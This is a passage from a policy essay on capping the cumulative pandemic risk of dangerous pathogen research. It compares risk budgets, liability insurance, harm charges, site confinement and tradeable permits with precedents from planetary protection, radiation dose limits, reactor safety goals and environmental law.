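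A regulator who cannot settle the rate can use an average. If 0.01% and 0.1% are equally likely, the average is 0.055%, and the budget allows 18 laboratory-years. A regulator who used the lower rate and allowed 100 would be accepting a risk of about 5%. Experts would still dispute how likely each rate is, but averaging prevents the regulator from ignoring the higher one.

The length of the period matters too, because risk accumulates each time the limit renews. A limit of 1% per decade, fully used each time, adds up to almost 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that even a very low yearly risk of a catastrophe that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects makes one almost certain eventually if the risk never falls. If the limit halved every decade, the total for all future decades would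 stay below 2%. A yearly ceiling could also stop funders from committing the decade's whole risk budget at the start.

The simplest unit for measuring total risk is the chance of a pandemic, but it treats mild and severe pandemics alike. Suppose two projects each have a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a pandemic. If the first virus would kill 290,000 people and the second 23 million, their expected deaths are 29 and 2,300 a year. Expected deaths is therefore the better unit, but it requires an estimate of each virus's death rate, which is also disputed. Fouchier argued that the recorded death rate for H5N1, about 60%, leaves out mild cases, and that the true rate could be orders of magnitude lower.

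The budget also has to include the risk that published findings will be misused. In the earlier example, a project had a total accident risk of 0.03% and a further misuse risk of 0.05% over 50 years. A regulator who counted only the present decade would miss most of the misuse risk, so it would be safer to count the full 0.08% against the budget when approving the project.

**Estimating each project's share.** Applicants would have a strong reason to understate their project's risk, since a lower estimate would use less of the risk budget. An independent assessor could instead set a standard risk estimate for each kind of experiment and accept a lower one only if the laboratory provided evidence, such as measured error rates. Outsiders would need to see the assessor's reasoning. Existing reviews are already hard for outsiders to check, and in January 2026 GAO recommended that the US health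 department publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risk of this research.

If the regulator divided up the risk budget by approving projects in order of application, laboratories would rush to apply first. A yearly competition could instead favour the projects with the most benefit for each unit of risk. The regulator would also want to hold some of the budget in reserve, in case a new virus started to spread in nature and laboratories needed to study it quickly.

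The regulator would set aside a project's whole share of the risk budget when it approved the project, so that work under way wouldn't have to stop if the budget ran out. It would increase the share if the experiments became more dangerous and take back what was left if they ended early.

Accident reports are harder to handle, because staff would have a reason to keep quiet if reporting an accident raised their laboratory's own share. Governments have a similar reason. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* observes that no country would want to appear on a list of places where laboratory breaches have caused outbreaks. A possible compromise is to use the reports to revise the standard rate for all similar laboratories, so that the reporting laboratory would bear only a small part of the cost.

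Once the regulator had committed the whole risk budget, it would approve nothing new until the next period unless a laboratory freed part of it by becoming safer or finishing a project early. The regulator might allow borrowing from the next period in an emergency, but frequent borrowing would make the limit meaningless.

Officials might also treat the limit as permission to use all of it. If there was room in the budget, reviewers might accept a proposal they would once have rejected. The regulator should therefore keep the ordinary test of each project's benefits and apply the budget only to projects that pass. It would also help if the regulator did not fund research itself, because then it would gain nothing from using up the budget.

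A fixed limit can stop valuable research, and this is hard to remedy. If the risk budget is full, the regulator could give an excellent project the share of a weaker one that hasn't started, but there may be no such project. Charging for risk avoids this problem because anyone willing to pay can go ahead.

### Adding expected harm to the cost of a grant

In *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) proposed that an independent assessor estimate the expected damage from a dangerous project, and that the project's budget include this amount as a cost. They developed the idea further in a journal article, *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). Both versions start from the Gryphon assessment, which quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits of the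 research only in words. Funders already compare projects with uncertain benefits when they award grants, so the proposal leaves that judgment to scientists and changes only the cost they weigh the benefits against.

Suppose two influenza projects each need $2 million, and one of them has an expected harm of $3 million. The funder would treat the dangerous one as costing $5 million, and would choose it only if it seemed at least two and a half times as valuable as the other. The laboratory could make its proposal more competitive by finding a safer way to do the experiment.

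Most of the cost of an accident falls on people who had no say in the research, which economists call an externality. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped through poorly maintained drains at Pirbright, a British research site. According to Farquhar and colleagues, nobody could show that a particular party had been negligent, so there was no claim for damages. The government paid for the slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business, and consumers paid more for food. In earlier notes, Cotton-Barratt suggests that the laboratory might have taken stricter precautions if it had known it would have to pay some of these costs.

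Scientists would be charged for the harm they might do to the public but not paid for the good. Cotton-Barratt defends this against the objection that it is unfair, arguing that the good is why research receives public money. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also want governments to increase life-science budgets to make up for the new charges, so that the total amount of research doesn't shrink. The increase would have to go to the field as a whole, because refunding each laboratory's own charge would leave dangerous work as cheap as before.

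### What would a laboratory-year cost?

The price of a laboratory-year is the chance that it causes a pandemic multiplied by the loss from a pandemic. The table sets the loss at $16 trillion, an estimate of the economic impact of COVID-19 that Roger Pielke also uses in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*.

| Estimate | Pandemic risk per laboratory-year | Price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, upper figure | 0.1% | $16 billion |
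| Klotz, 2019 | 0.037% | $5.9 billion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, lower figure | 0.01% | $1.6 billion |
| Fouchier | 2.5 to 30 in a trillion | $40 to $480 |

Fouchier's figure is the chance that an infected worker passes the virus to at least one other person, so the price for a pandemic would be even lower. But $16 trillion may be too low an estimate of the loss. In a project for a 2024 course on pandemics, Easton Smith estimates that COVID-19 cost the United States alone more than $14 trillion.

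The advanced laboratory's H5N1 project in the Sandia test case cost $2 million. A charge of $1.6 billion, 800 times as much, would almost certainly end the project, while a charge of $480 would be too small to matter. The charge would therefore act as a ban if Lipsitch and Inglesby are right and have no effect if Fouchier is right. The proposal avoids having to measure benefits, but it depends entirely on an absolute estimate of risk, which is the number specialists dispute most and one that Gryphon itself did not trust.

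Farquhar and colleagues accept that the estimates are very uncertain, but they prefer an explicit number to an unstated one because people can argue about it openly. An assessor who was unsure which estimate was right could again use an average. If there is a one in ten chance that the 0.01% rate is correct, and Fouchier is right otherwise, the price is $160 million a year. It would fall to $2 million only if the assessor were about 99.9% sure of Fouchier's figures. Given the objections to those figures, nobody could reasonably be that sure, so a price that reflected this doubt would probably be high enough to stop most of this work.

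A price makes sponsors pay for the expected harm of their projects, but it doesn't fix the total risk. At a risk of 0.01% per laboratory-year and a price of $1.6 billion, the total depends on how many sponsors are willing to pay. Five laboratories would create a risk of 0.05% a year, and 50 would create 0.5%. Someone who wants research to do as much good as possible on average would accept either result, if the price is correct and each sponsor has judged the benefits well. But someone who refuses to accept a risk of more than 1% per decade would object to 50 laboratories, because they would reach that limit in two years. The government could then raise the price until enough sponsors dropped out, but it wouldn't know beforehand how high the price had to be.

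### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two ways to set the price. In one, the law would make a laboratory strictly liable for accidents in a defined class of dangerous research, so it would have to pay for the damage even if nobody had been negligent. The laboratory would also have to insure against these claims, and the premium would become part of the cost of each grant.

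Liability alone isn't enough, because a university cannot pay out more than it owns. If $5 billion in damages would bankrupt it, it has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $5 billion or $5 trillion. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". An insurer has more money at stake and could offer lower premiums to laboratories with better equipment or procedures. But insurance might make a laboratory careless, so the proposal would require the laboratory to pay the first part of any claim.

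The insurance industry doesn't have enough money to cover a pandemic. Insurers buy their own cover from reinsurers, whose total capital in 2022 was $638 billion, according to Pielke. A $16 trillion loss is 25 times as large. Reinsurance leaders told Pielke that they could insure this research, except for losses large enough to threaten their companies' survival.

The law would therefore have to cap liability, which would greatly reduce the premium. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the required insurance might be in the billions of dollars. With a $10 billion cap and a risk of 0.01% a year, the fair premium for a pandemic is $1 million, before the insurer's costs and profit. That is 1/1,600 of the expected harm. Even a cap of $638 billion, which would put every reinsurer's capital at risk, raises the premium to only about $64 million. A $1 million premium would still be half the cost of the Sandia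 project, enough to make a funder reconsider. But it would not cover the laboratory's expected harm, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that regulators would still have to control the most extreme risks.

Farquhar and colleagues compare the scheme with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes American nuclear operators strictly liable for accidents and requires them to buy as much insurance as the market offers. The operators must also jointly cover more than $10 billion of further costs, but they don't have to set this money aside, so the industry might not have it when it is needed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as a safer way to raise the cap. Investors in these bonds provide the money at the start and lose it if the disaster they cover happens.

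Insurers might refuse to offer cover, because the market would be small and a good model of the risk might cost more to build than the business would earn. Farquhar and colleagues reply that insurers already sell cover for terrorism, which is also hard to model, and that governments could pay for the models. According to NTI, private-sector experts at a 2018 meeting in London were concerned that there were no international standards for judging the risks of dual-use experiments, and insurance requirements would be unlikely without such standards. Basic legal questions were also still open in October 2026. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* asks which country's courts would decide a case if an infection crossed borders, and how to divide responsibility if one company supplied an AI model, another made the biological material and a third ran the experiment.

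Pielke would allow risky pandemic research only if private companies were willing to insure it. If no company would, that would strongly suggest the work is too dangerous. But a refusal could also mean that the market is too small or the data too poor. With a low enough cap on liability, insurers might cover very dangerous work, because they would not have to pay the full cost of the worst outcome. Insurability is therefore a poor test of whether a project is acceptable.

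The profit motive should discourage an insurer from accepting a laboratory's overly optimistic estimate, but only for losses below the cap. Neither the insurer nor the laboratory would lose more if a $20 billion outbreak became a $16 trillion pandemic. Insurance would probably work best for accidents like the one at Pirbright, where the damage is large but the insurer can pay.

Liability would work badly for misuse. It would be hard to prove in court that a terrorist had relied on a particular paper, and Cotton-Barratt would limit liability to direct consequences, such as the release of a virus made in the laboratory. That would put no price on the misuse of published findings, which may be as serious a risk as accidents.

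### A charge set by a central body

In the other version, a government-appointed body would estimate the risk of each kind of experiment, much as Gryphon did but without assessing the benefits. It would convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which governments derive from how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying. A laboratory would pay the charge before doing the work. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the money should most naturally go to the agencies that would have to deal with a pandemic.

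This version doesn't require insurers or a court case, so it can cover misuse as well as accidents. It doesn't require a cap either, so the body could charge the full $1.6 billion, or let insurance cover the first $10 billion of damage and charge for the rest.

But the body would lose no money if it set the charge too low. Laboratories and their supporters could press for a lower figure and critics for a higher one, and both would find many assumptions to dispute. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open who should make the assessments and whether one country should keep money paid for a risk to the whole world. Another difficulty is that governments fund much of this research. A government might give its science agency extra money to pay a charge to its health agency. The charge would then change behaviour only if the science agency could spend that money on safer work instead.

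The 2026 American policy uses money only to punish violations. Besides losing federal funds, an institution that makes a false certification may face claims under a law against defrauding the government, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). These penalties encourage institutions to certify honestly, but a laboratory that follows the rules pays nothing for the risk it creates.

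### Confining the work to a few sites

A government could also limit where the research may happen, which would avoid having to estimate each project's risk. The Congressional Research Service has listed this option for Congress. Müller (2012) argued in *A Plea for Caution* that research on the deadlier of the two ferret-adapted viruses should take place only in a few selected BSL-4 laboratories, and only if a project could do a great deal to prevent a pandemic. Klotz likewise wanted a pause until the work was limited to "only a few special BSL4+ labs".

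Moving the same work to fewer laboratories doesn't by itself reduce the accident risk. By Klotz's figures, the 14 institutions have a combined pandemic risk of about 0.5% a year. If three sites took over all their experiments and were no safer, that risk wouldn't change. If the three sites were ten times as safe, it would fall to about 0.5% a decade, within the 1% limit. Klotz thinks a tenfold improvement is reasonable for mechanical failures but probably too optimistic once human error is included.

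Smith, a student, proposes a "BSL-5" standard for remote sites where staff would live in permanent quarantine. Unlike the quarantine at Fouchier's laboratory, this would keep an infected worker away from the public even if nobody had noticed the exposure. Recruitment would probably be difficult, and some good scientists would leave the field rather than live on site.

Confining the work to a few sites makes other controls easier. Inspectors can visit three sites often, and counting laboratory-years becomes simple. Governments could also spend more on safety at each site, as the American Society for Microbiology prefers. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues for investing in facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful research, according to Infection Control Today (2026). But capping the number of sites limits total risk only if the amount of work at each site is also capped.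 Three sites with robots could run more experiments than 14 ordinary laboratories do now. Confinement also doesn't stop people from misusing published results.

### Tradeable permits

Tradeable permits combine a fixed total with a price. A regulator that capped the risk of a pandemic at 1% per decade could issue 100 permits, each allowing a 0.01% chance, and let laboratories buy and sell them. No one seems to have proposed such permits for pathogen research in detail, so this is also hypothetical.

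If each permit covered a risk of 0.01% a year, a laboratory with a risk of 0.1% would need ten permits a year. If safeguards costing $3 million a year cut its risk to 0.02%, it would need only two and could sell the other eight. The safeguards would pay for themselves if permits cost more than $375,000 each. Laboratories that could reduce their risk cheaply would do so, and permits would go to those willing to pay the most for them. The regulator would not have to guess the right price, as it would if it charged laboratories for their risk.

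The total risk would exceed the cap if the laboratories' risks were underestimated. If every laboratory were ten times as dangerous as its permits assumed, the 100 permits would allow a risk of about 9.5% instead of 1%. Trading also gives laboratories another reason to understate their risk, because they could sell the permits they appeared not to need. The regulator would need the same independent assessments as for an ordinary budget.

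A market with about 14 buyers might also work badly. One rich institution could buy most of the permits to keep out its rivals. A drug company with a profitable product could outbid a public laboratory studying a disease of poor countries, even if the laboratory's work would save more lives. The regulator could reserve some permits for public research, but it would then have to judge the benefits itself. Auctioning the first permits would be fairer than giving them out free according to past work, which would reward the laboratories that had taken the most risk.

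### Who could set a limit for the world?

A pandemic can reach every country, but a national regulator controls only the work within its borders or under its funding. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's research keeps the risk of that research causing a pandemic to 1% per decade. If laboratories elsewhere do the rest with the same risk per experiment, the world's total is about 4%. The country could count foreign risks against its limit, but then research allowed by other governments could use up the limit and force the country's own laboratories to close. If it ignored foreign risks, its people could face a much higher risk than the limit.

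Müller argued that these decisions should be made above the level of funders and local safety committees, and suggested an international panel of experts, perhaps under the World Health Organization. Funders would require the panel's approval before paying for work that made a dangerous pathogen more harmful or changed which hosts it infects. The panel could keep a worldwide account of risk, but its members' expertise would not entitle them to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Farquhar and colleagues want elected legislatures, or a body accountable to voters, to make such judgments. The world has no such body, so governments would have to agree on the limit among themselves.

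Countries that agreed to cap total risk would also have to divide the permitted risk among themselves. Shares based on existing research would favour countries that already have many laboratories, and equal shares would favour small countries. Under a permit system, shares based on population would give most of the permits to countries that do little of this research. Those countries could sell their permits or refuse to, so people exposed to the risk would gain either money or some control over it. Countries with many laboratories would probably resist this.

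Some work would stay outside any agreement. Pielke expects some countries to ignore an insurance requirement and some military or secret research to continue unseen, and suggests that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons might offer a model. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that leading journals require proof of insurance before publishing certain papers. This could influence scientists who want to publish in those journals but work in countries without an insurance requirement. It would not affect anyone who intended to keep the work secret. Farquhar and colleagues also expect many researchers to stay at leading laboratories even if charges are lower abroad, though the evidence on whether restrictions move work elsewhere is poor.

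A country can still act alone, as Pielke points out for the United States and the European Union. The American policy directs a group of agencies to consider further regulation or legislation, including for privately funded research, according to Infection Control Today. A national limit would have to leave room for risks the government cannot control, including those from research it does not know about.

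## Have other fields limited total risk across many actors?

Countries have divided a limit on total risk among themselves at least once, to protect other planets from microbes carried by spacecraft. If bacteria from Earth grew on Mars, scientists might later mistake them for Martian life. In the 1960s the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international group of scientists, began to set numerical limits on the chance of contamination.

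At first the limits applied to each mission. According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, COSPAR decided in 1964 that a landing craft should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a living organism. An unsterilised craft meant to fly past or orbit a planet should have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting it. One projection at the time was for 60 landers and 30 other missions to Mars. If each had reached its limit, the chance of at least one of these events would have been about 0.7%.

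In 1969 COSPAR agreed to limit the total chance of contaminating a planet during the whole "period of biological exploration" to 1 in 1,000. One definition set that period at 20 years, from 1968 to 1988.

NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), a history of planetary protection, reports how the permitted risk was divided among countries. The United States and the Soviet Union were each allowed a risk of 0.044%, and all other countries together were allowed 0.012%. The two countries with large space programmes therefore had 88% of the total.

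COSPAR left each country to divide its own share. NASA's planetary quarantine officer gave each American mission part of the American share of 0.044%, depending on the type of mission and how many similar ones NASA expected to fly. A contractor kept a running estimate of the chance that past missions had contaminated a planet. The two Viking missions to Mars began with 0.0072% each. After earlier Mariner missions went well, the officer raised their combined allowance to 0.02%, nearly half the American share. A risk budget for pathogen research would need the same kind of running account.

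To check whether a mission was within its share, engineers multiplied six numbers:

chance of contamination = N × R × S × I × L × G

- N is the number of organisms on the craft before sterilisation
- R is the fraction left after sterilisation
- S is the chance that an organism survives the flight
- I is the chance that the craft reaches the surface
- L is the chance that the organism gets out of the craft
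- G is the chance that it then grows

Suppose a lander starts with 300,000 organisms and heating leaves 30 of them alive, roughly what NASA assumed for the spores on Viking's surfaces. Suppose also that the lander is certain to reach Mars, that a tenth of the 30 survive the flight, and that a tenth of those survivors get out of the lander. If each organism that gets out has a 1 in 10,000 chance of growing, the chance of contamination is about 0.003%, within Viking's original share. If the chance of growing is 1 in 100, the chance of contamination is about 0.3%, more than 40 times that share.

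### Why COSPAR gave up the calculation

Nobody knew the chance of growth, and estimates made between 1964 and 1978 varied by as much as a factor of 10 billion. In the early 1960s, a NASA specialist put it close to 1. After Viking studied Mars, the National Research Council put it in a report at 1 in 10 million for the polar caps and less than 1 in 10 billion for the rest of the surface. At the lower value, the lander in the example would hardly have needed sterilising. The council's figures were subjective, and other scientists disputed them.

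In 1984 COSPAR replaced the calculation with categories based on where a mission was going and what it would do there. Under the rules in force in the mid-2000s, a Mars lander that was not looking for life could carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. Engineers can estimate a lander's spore count from samples. But the limit for each lander was the same however many others flew, so COSPAR was again judging missions one at a time. The National Research Council endorsed the change in 1992, after concluding that the chance of contaminating Mars was difficult and perhaps impossible to estimate.

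The formula remained in use for missions to icy moons such as Europa, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission. In 2012 a committee of the National Academies recommended abandoning it there too. The committee argued that engineers could not estimate most of the factors to within orders of magnitude of their true values. It also objected to multiplying factors that were not independent. A microbe that can withstand radiation during the flight is more likely to withstand it near Europa, so multiplying the two survival rates counts some of the same deaths twice and understates the risk. Fouchier's estimate for the Rotterdam laboratory has a similar weakness, because it multiplies factors for safeguards that can fail together.

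The committee preferred a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether microbes could reach a place where they might grow. If the evidence ruled out contamination at any step, the mission would not need the strictest precautions. This avoids false precision, but nobody can add up the answers from several missions into a total risk.

Enforcement was weak throughout. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) notes that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds every spacefaring country. But NASA describes COSPAR's own policy as not legally binding, and COSPAR depended on each country to apply it.

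The limits still affected how NASA designed its missions. Flight controllers first aimed spacecraft to miss the planet and corrected the course later, so that a craft would fly past if they lost control of it. Engineers put bacteria into rocket engines and fired the engines into a test chamber to find out whether a five-ton engine needed sterilising.

National shares and a running account could work for pathogen research too, but COSPAR's task was much easier. Two countries did most of the exploring, launches were hard to hide, and the period of exploration was supposed to end. Even so, the limit on the total lasted only about 15 years, largely because nobody could settle one number in the formula. The chance that a laboratory infection spreads widely is disputed too. A pathogen regulator might therefore do better to limit the total of something inspectors can count, such as laboratory-years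 of each kind of work.

### Radiation from several sources

Radiation regulators can add up doses from different sources because they are measured in the same unit. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of experts, recommends that members of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from regulated sources. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* explains that dose limits apply to the sum of a person's exposures within a category, either at work or as a member of the public. They don't apply to medical treatment. If a nuclear plant and a waste store both expose a villager to radiation, the two doses count towards one limit.

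The plant's operator doesn't control the dose from the waste store, so the ICRP also recommends a lower ceiling for each source, called a dose constraint. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2011) describes it as a value that planners should aim to keep all doses below. If the constraint is 0.3 millisieverts a year, a person who receives the full amount from three sources gets 0.9, which is still within the limit. The regulator can then approve each source without studying the others, as long as nobody lives near more than three.

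Regulators can add doses because "effective dose" expresses different kinds of exposure in one unit. As ICRPaedia points out, adding them relies on assuming that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. Scientists still argue about that assumption at low doses, but regulators can use the unit without settling the argument. Workers wear badges that record their exposure, and specialists calculate the public's dose from measured releases. The ICRP can't enforce the dose limits it recommends, but many governments have put them into law. Employers must then plan work so that nobody exceeds the limits, which may mean reassigning a worker who is close to one.

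The limit protects each person but does not cap the total harm to the population. If ten more plants opened beside ten different towns, every resident could stay within the limit even though more people were exposed.

A constraint on each laboratory would help a government that can't see all the world's research, because the government could leave room for the risk from laboratories it doesn't control. But a radiation source mainly affects people nearby, whereas a pandemic from any laboratory in the world can reach everyone. Suppose the world's limit were a 0.1% chance of a pandemic each year, shared equally among the 55 operating BSL-3+ laboratories that Global BioLabs counted. Each would be allowed about 0.0018%, less than a fifth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate for an influenza laboratory, and that allowance would have to shrink whenever another laboratory opened. Inspectors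 also have no equivalent of the radiation badge, since they can't measure the chance of an accident that hasn't happened.

### Reactor safety and the size of the fleet

Nuclear regulators face that problem as well, because serious reactor accidents are rare. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces how the agency, which licenses American reactors, chose its risk targets. In 1986 it adopted two numerical goals for people living near a plant. For people within a mile, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death from other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. In 1990 the commission endorsed a benchmark for the reactor itself, a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

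None of these figures depends on how many reactors there are. The United States has about 95 power reactors, and the world has about 440. The table shows what would happen if every reactor's risk of core damage were exactly at the benchmark.

| Reactors | Average time between core-damage accidents | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 95 (United States) | 105 years | 9% |
| 440 (world) | 23 years | 36% |
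| 880 (twice the world's present number) | 11 years | 59% |

Many reactors should do better than the benchmark, and core damage does not always kill people. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 destroyed much of a reactor's core but released little radiation. Still, if the number of reactors in the world doubled, accidents could happen twice as often even if every reactor stayed within the benchmark.

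Some of the people who first proposed the figure of 1 in 10,000 were considering the whole fleet of reactors. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested it so that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen about once in several decades across the expected number of reactors. Engineers at General Atomic linked it to the projected lifetime of the entire American nuclear programme. But when regulators use the figure as a rate per reactor, it doesn't become stricter as the fleet grows.

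The commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had suggested another approach in 1980, limiting deaths per unit of electricity. It proposed a ceiling of ten delayed cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, compared with an estimated 10 to 200 deaths from the pollution of a coal plant producing the same amount. Such a rule lets total risk grow, but only along with the benefit. The commission did not adopt that ceiling. It kept a general goal that nuclear power should be about as safe for society as competing ways of generating electricity, or safer. A similar rule for pathogen research would need a measure of useful output comparable to the kilowatt-hour, which research does not have.

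The commission estimates the chance of core damage with models of how equipment and operators fail. It considered the results too uncertain to use as licensing standards, so a plant doesn't lose its licence for missing the benchmark. But the figure does affect whether the commission orders safety improvements beyond the basic legal standard. Such an improvement must bring a substantial gain and justify its cost. Lowering the yearly chance of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 clearly counts as substantial.

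The advisory committee argued for using the goals to judge the regulations, by asking whether plants built and run under those regulations are safe enough as a class. This could work for pathogen research. A regulator could estimate the average risk of laboratories that follow the rules by sampling them, without needing a reliable number for each one. To get the total risk, it would then have to multiply that average by the number of laboratories, which may be harder to count than reactors because every reactor has a licence.

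The commission also left sabotage out of its goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. Regulators of pathogen research would find it harder to leave out misuse, since Gryphon found that misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents.

### Cumulative effects in environmental law

American environmental law instead requires officials to consider the total without setting a limit. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 makes federal agencies assess the effects of major projects before they go ahead. Regulations issued in 1978 told agencies to consider each project's effects together with those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. They also barred agencies from making a project look insignificant by breaking it into small parts, as a laboratory might do by splitting one dangerous proposal into ten.

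The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew these regulations in April 2025 and left agencies to use their own procedures. The following month the Supreme Court narrowed what the law itself requires. The case, summarised in ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. A lower court had faulted the agency that approved the railway for not looking closely enough at the drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that the agency did not have to consider projects separate from the railway in time or place.

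Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, add that agencies need not analyse effects outside their control, and that courts must give them substantial deference. Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, thinks the ruling breaks little new ground. Even if the firm is right, an agency that funds one laboratory could probably decide not to study the risks from laboratories it neither funds nor controls, and a court would be unlikely to object.

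The law never capped total harm. The Supreme Court called it purely procedural, meaning an agency may go ahead with a harmful project once it has properly considered the harm. Agencies often describe effects in words or in units that can't be added together. Enforcement has depended largely on someone suing, but a successful lawsuit could delay a project for years or lead an agency to change it.

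Opponents of government research used the law too, with mixed results. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (ELR, 1987), an appeals court held that the Department of Agriculture did not need a programme-wide statement for its research on faster-growing and more productive animals. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (ELR, 1989), a court held that NIH did not have to update its statement on DNA research, because new developments had not increased the risk.

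### The Army's statement of 1989

The same campaign group had more success with the Defense Department, which it sued over research on defences against biological weapons. The department settled in 1987 and agreed to finish a full environmental study within about two years while the research continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Dept. Agrees to Study Risk of Biological Research by Military*.

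The U.S. Army's *Final Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (1989) covers a whole programme of pathogen research at three main sites and more than 100 others, in 27 states and three foreign countries. The Army divided the work into seven categories, including high-hazard organisms, toxins and genetically engineered microbes. It examined the three main sites in detail, along with others chosen to represent the rest, and considered the worst accidents it thought credible.

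The Army concluded that the programme posed no significant risk to the public. Its summary reports that no site or activity could have a catastrophic accident, but gives no combined probability for all the sites. Small risks at more than 100 sites could add up. An appendix estimates infection rates among laboratory workers at Fort Detrick, the Army's main centre for medical research on biological weapons, but these rates don't measure the programme's total risk.

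The Army also pointed out that in 45 years its biological research had not infected anyone outside the workforce. That record is reassuring, but it can't rule out a yearly chance of such an infection as high as about 7%, by the same rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to Fouchier's figures. Jeremy Rifkin, who led the campaign group, had called the 1988 draft "shoddy and incomplete", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Germ Research Risk Discounted by Army*.

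The statement compared only two options in detail, continuing the programme or ending it. The Army had considered stopping tests with airborne particles and pausing work on genetically engineered microbes, but rejected both as unreasonable. Readers therefore could not tell whether a smaller programme would have kept most of the benefit with much less risk, which a portfolio assessment should show. The Army chose to continue the programme and found that no additional safety measures were justified.

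The Army planned to use the statement for later projects too. Officials would compare each new proposal with the work the statement covered, and analyse it further only if it was not similar enough. This saves effort and gives unusual proposals closer attention, but the programme could add a great deal of familiar work without anyone estimating its total risk again.
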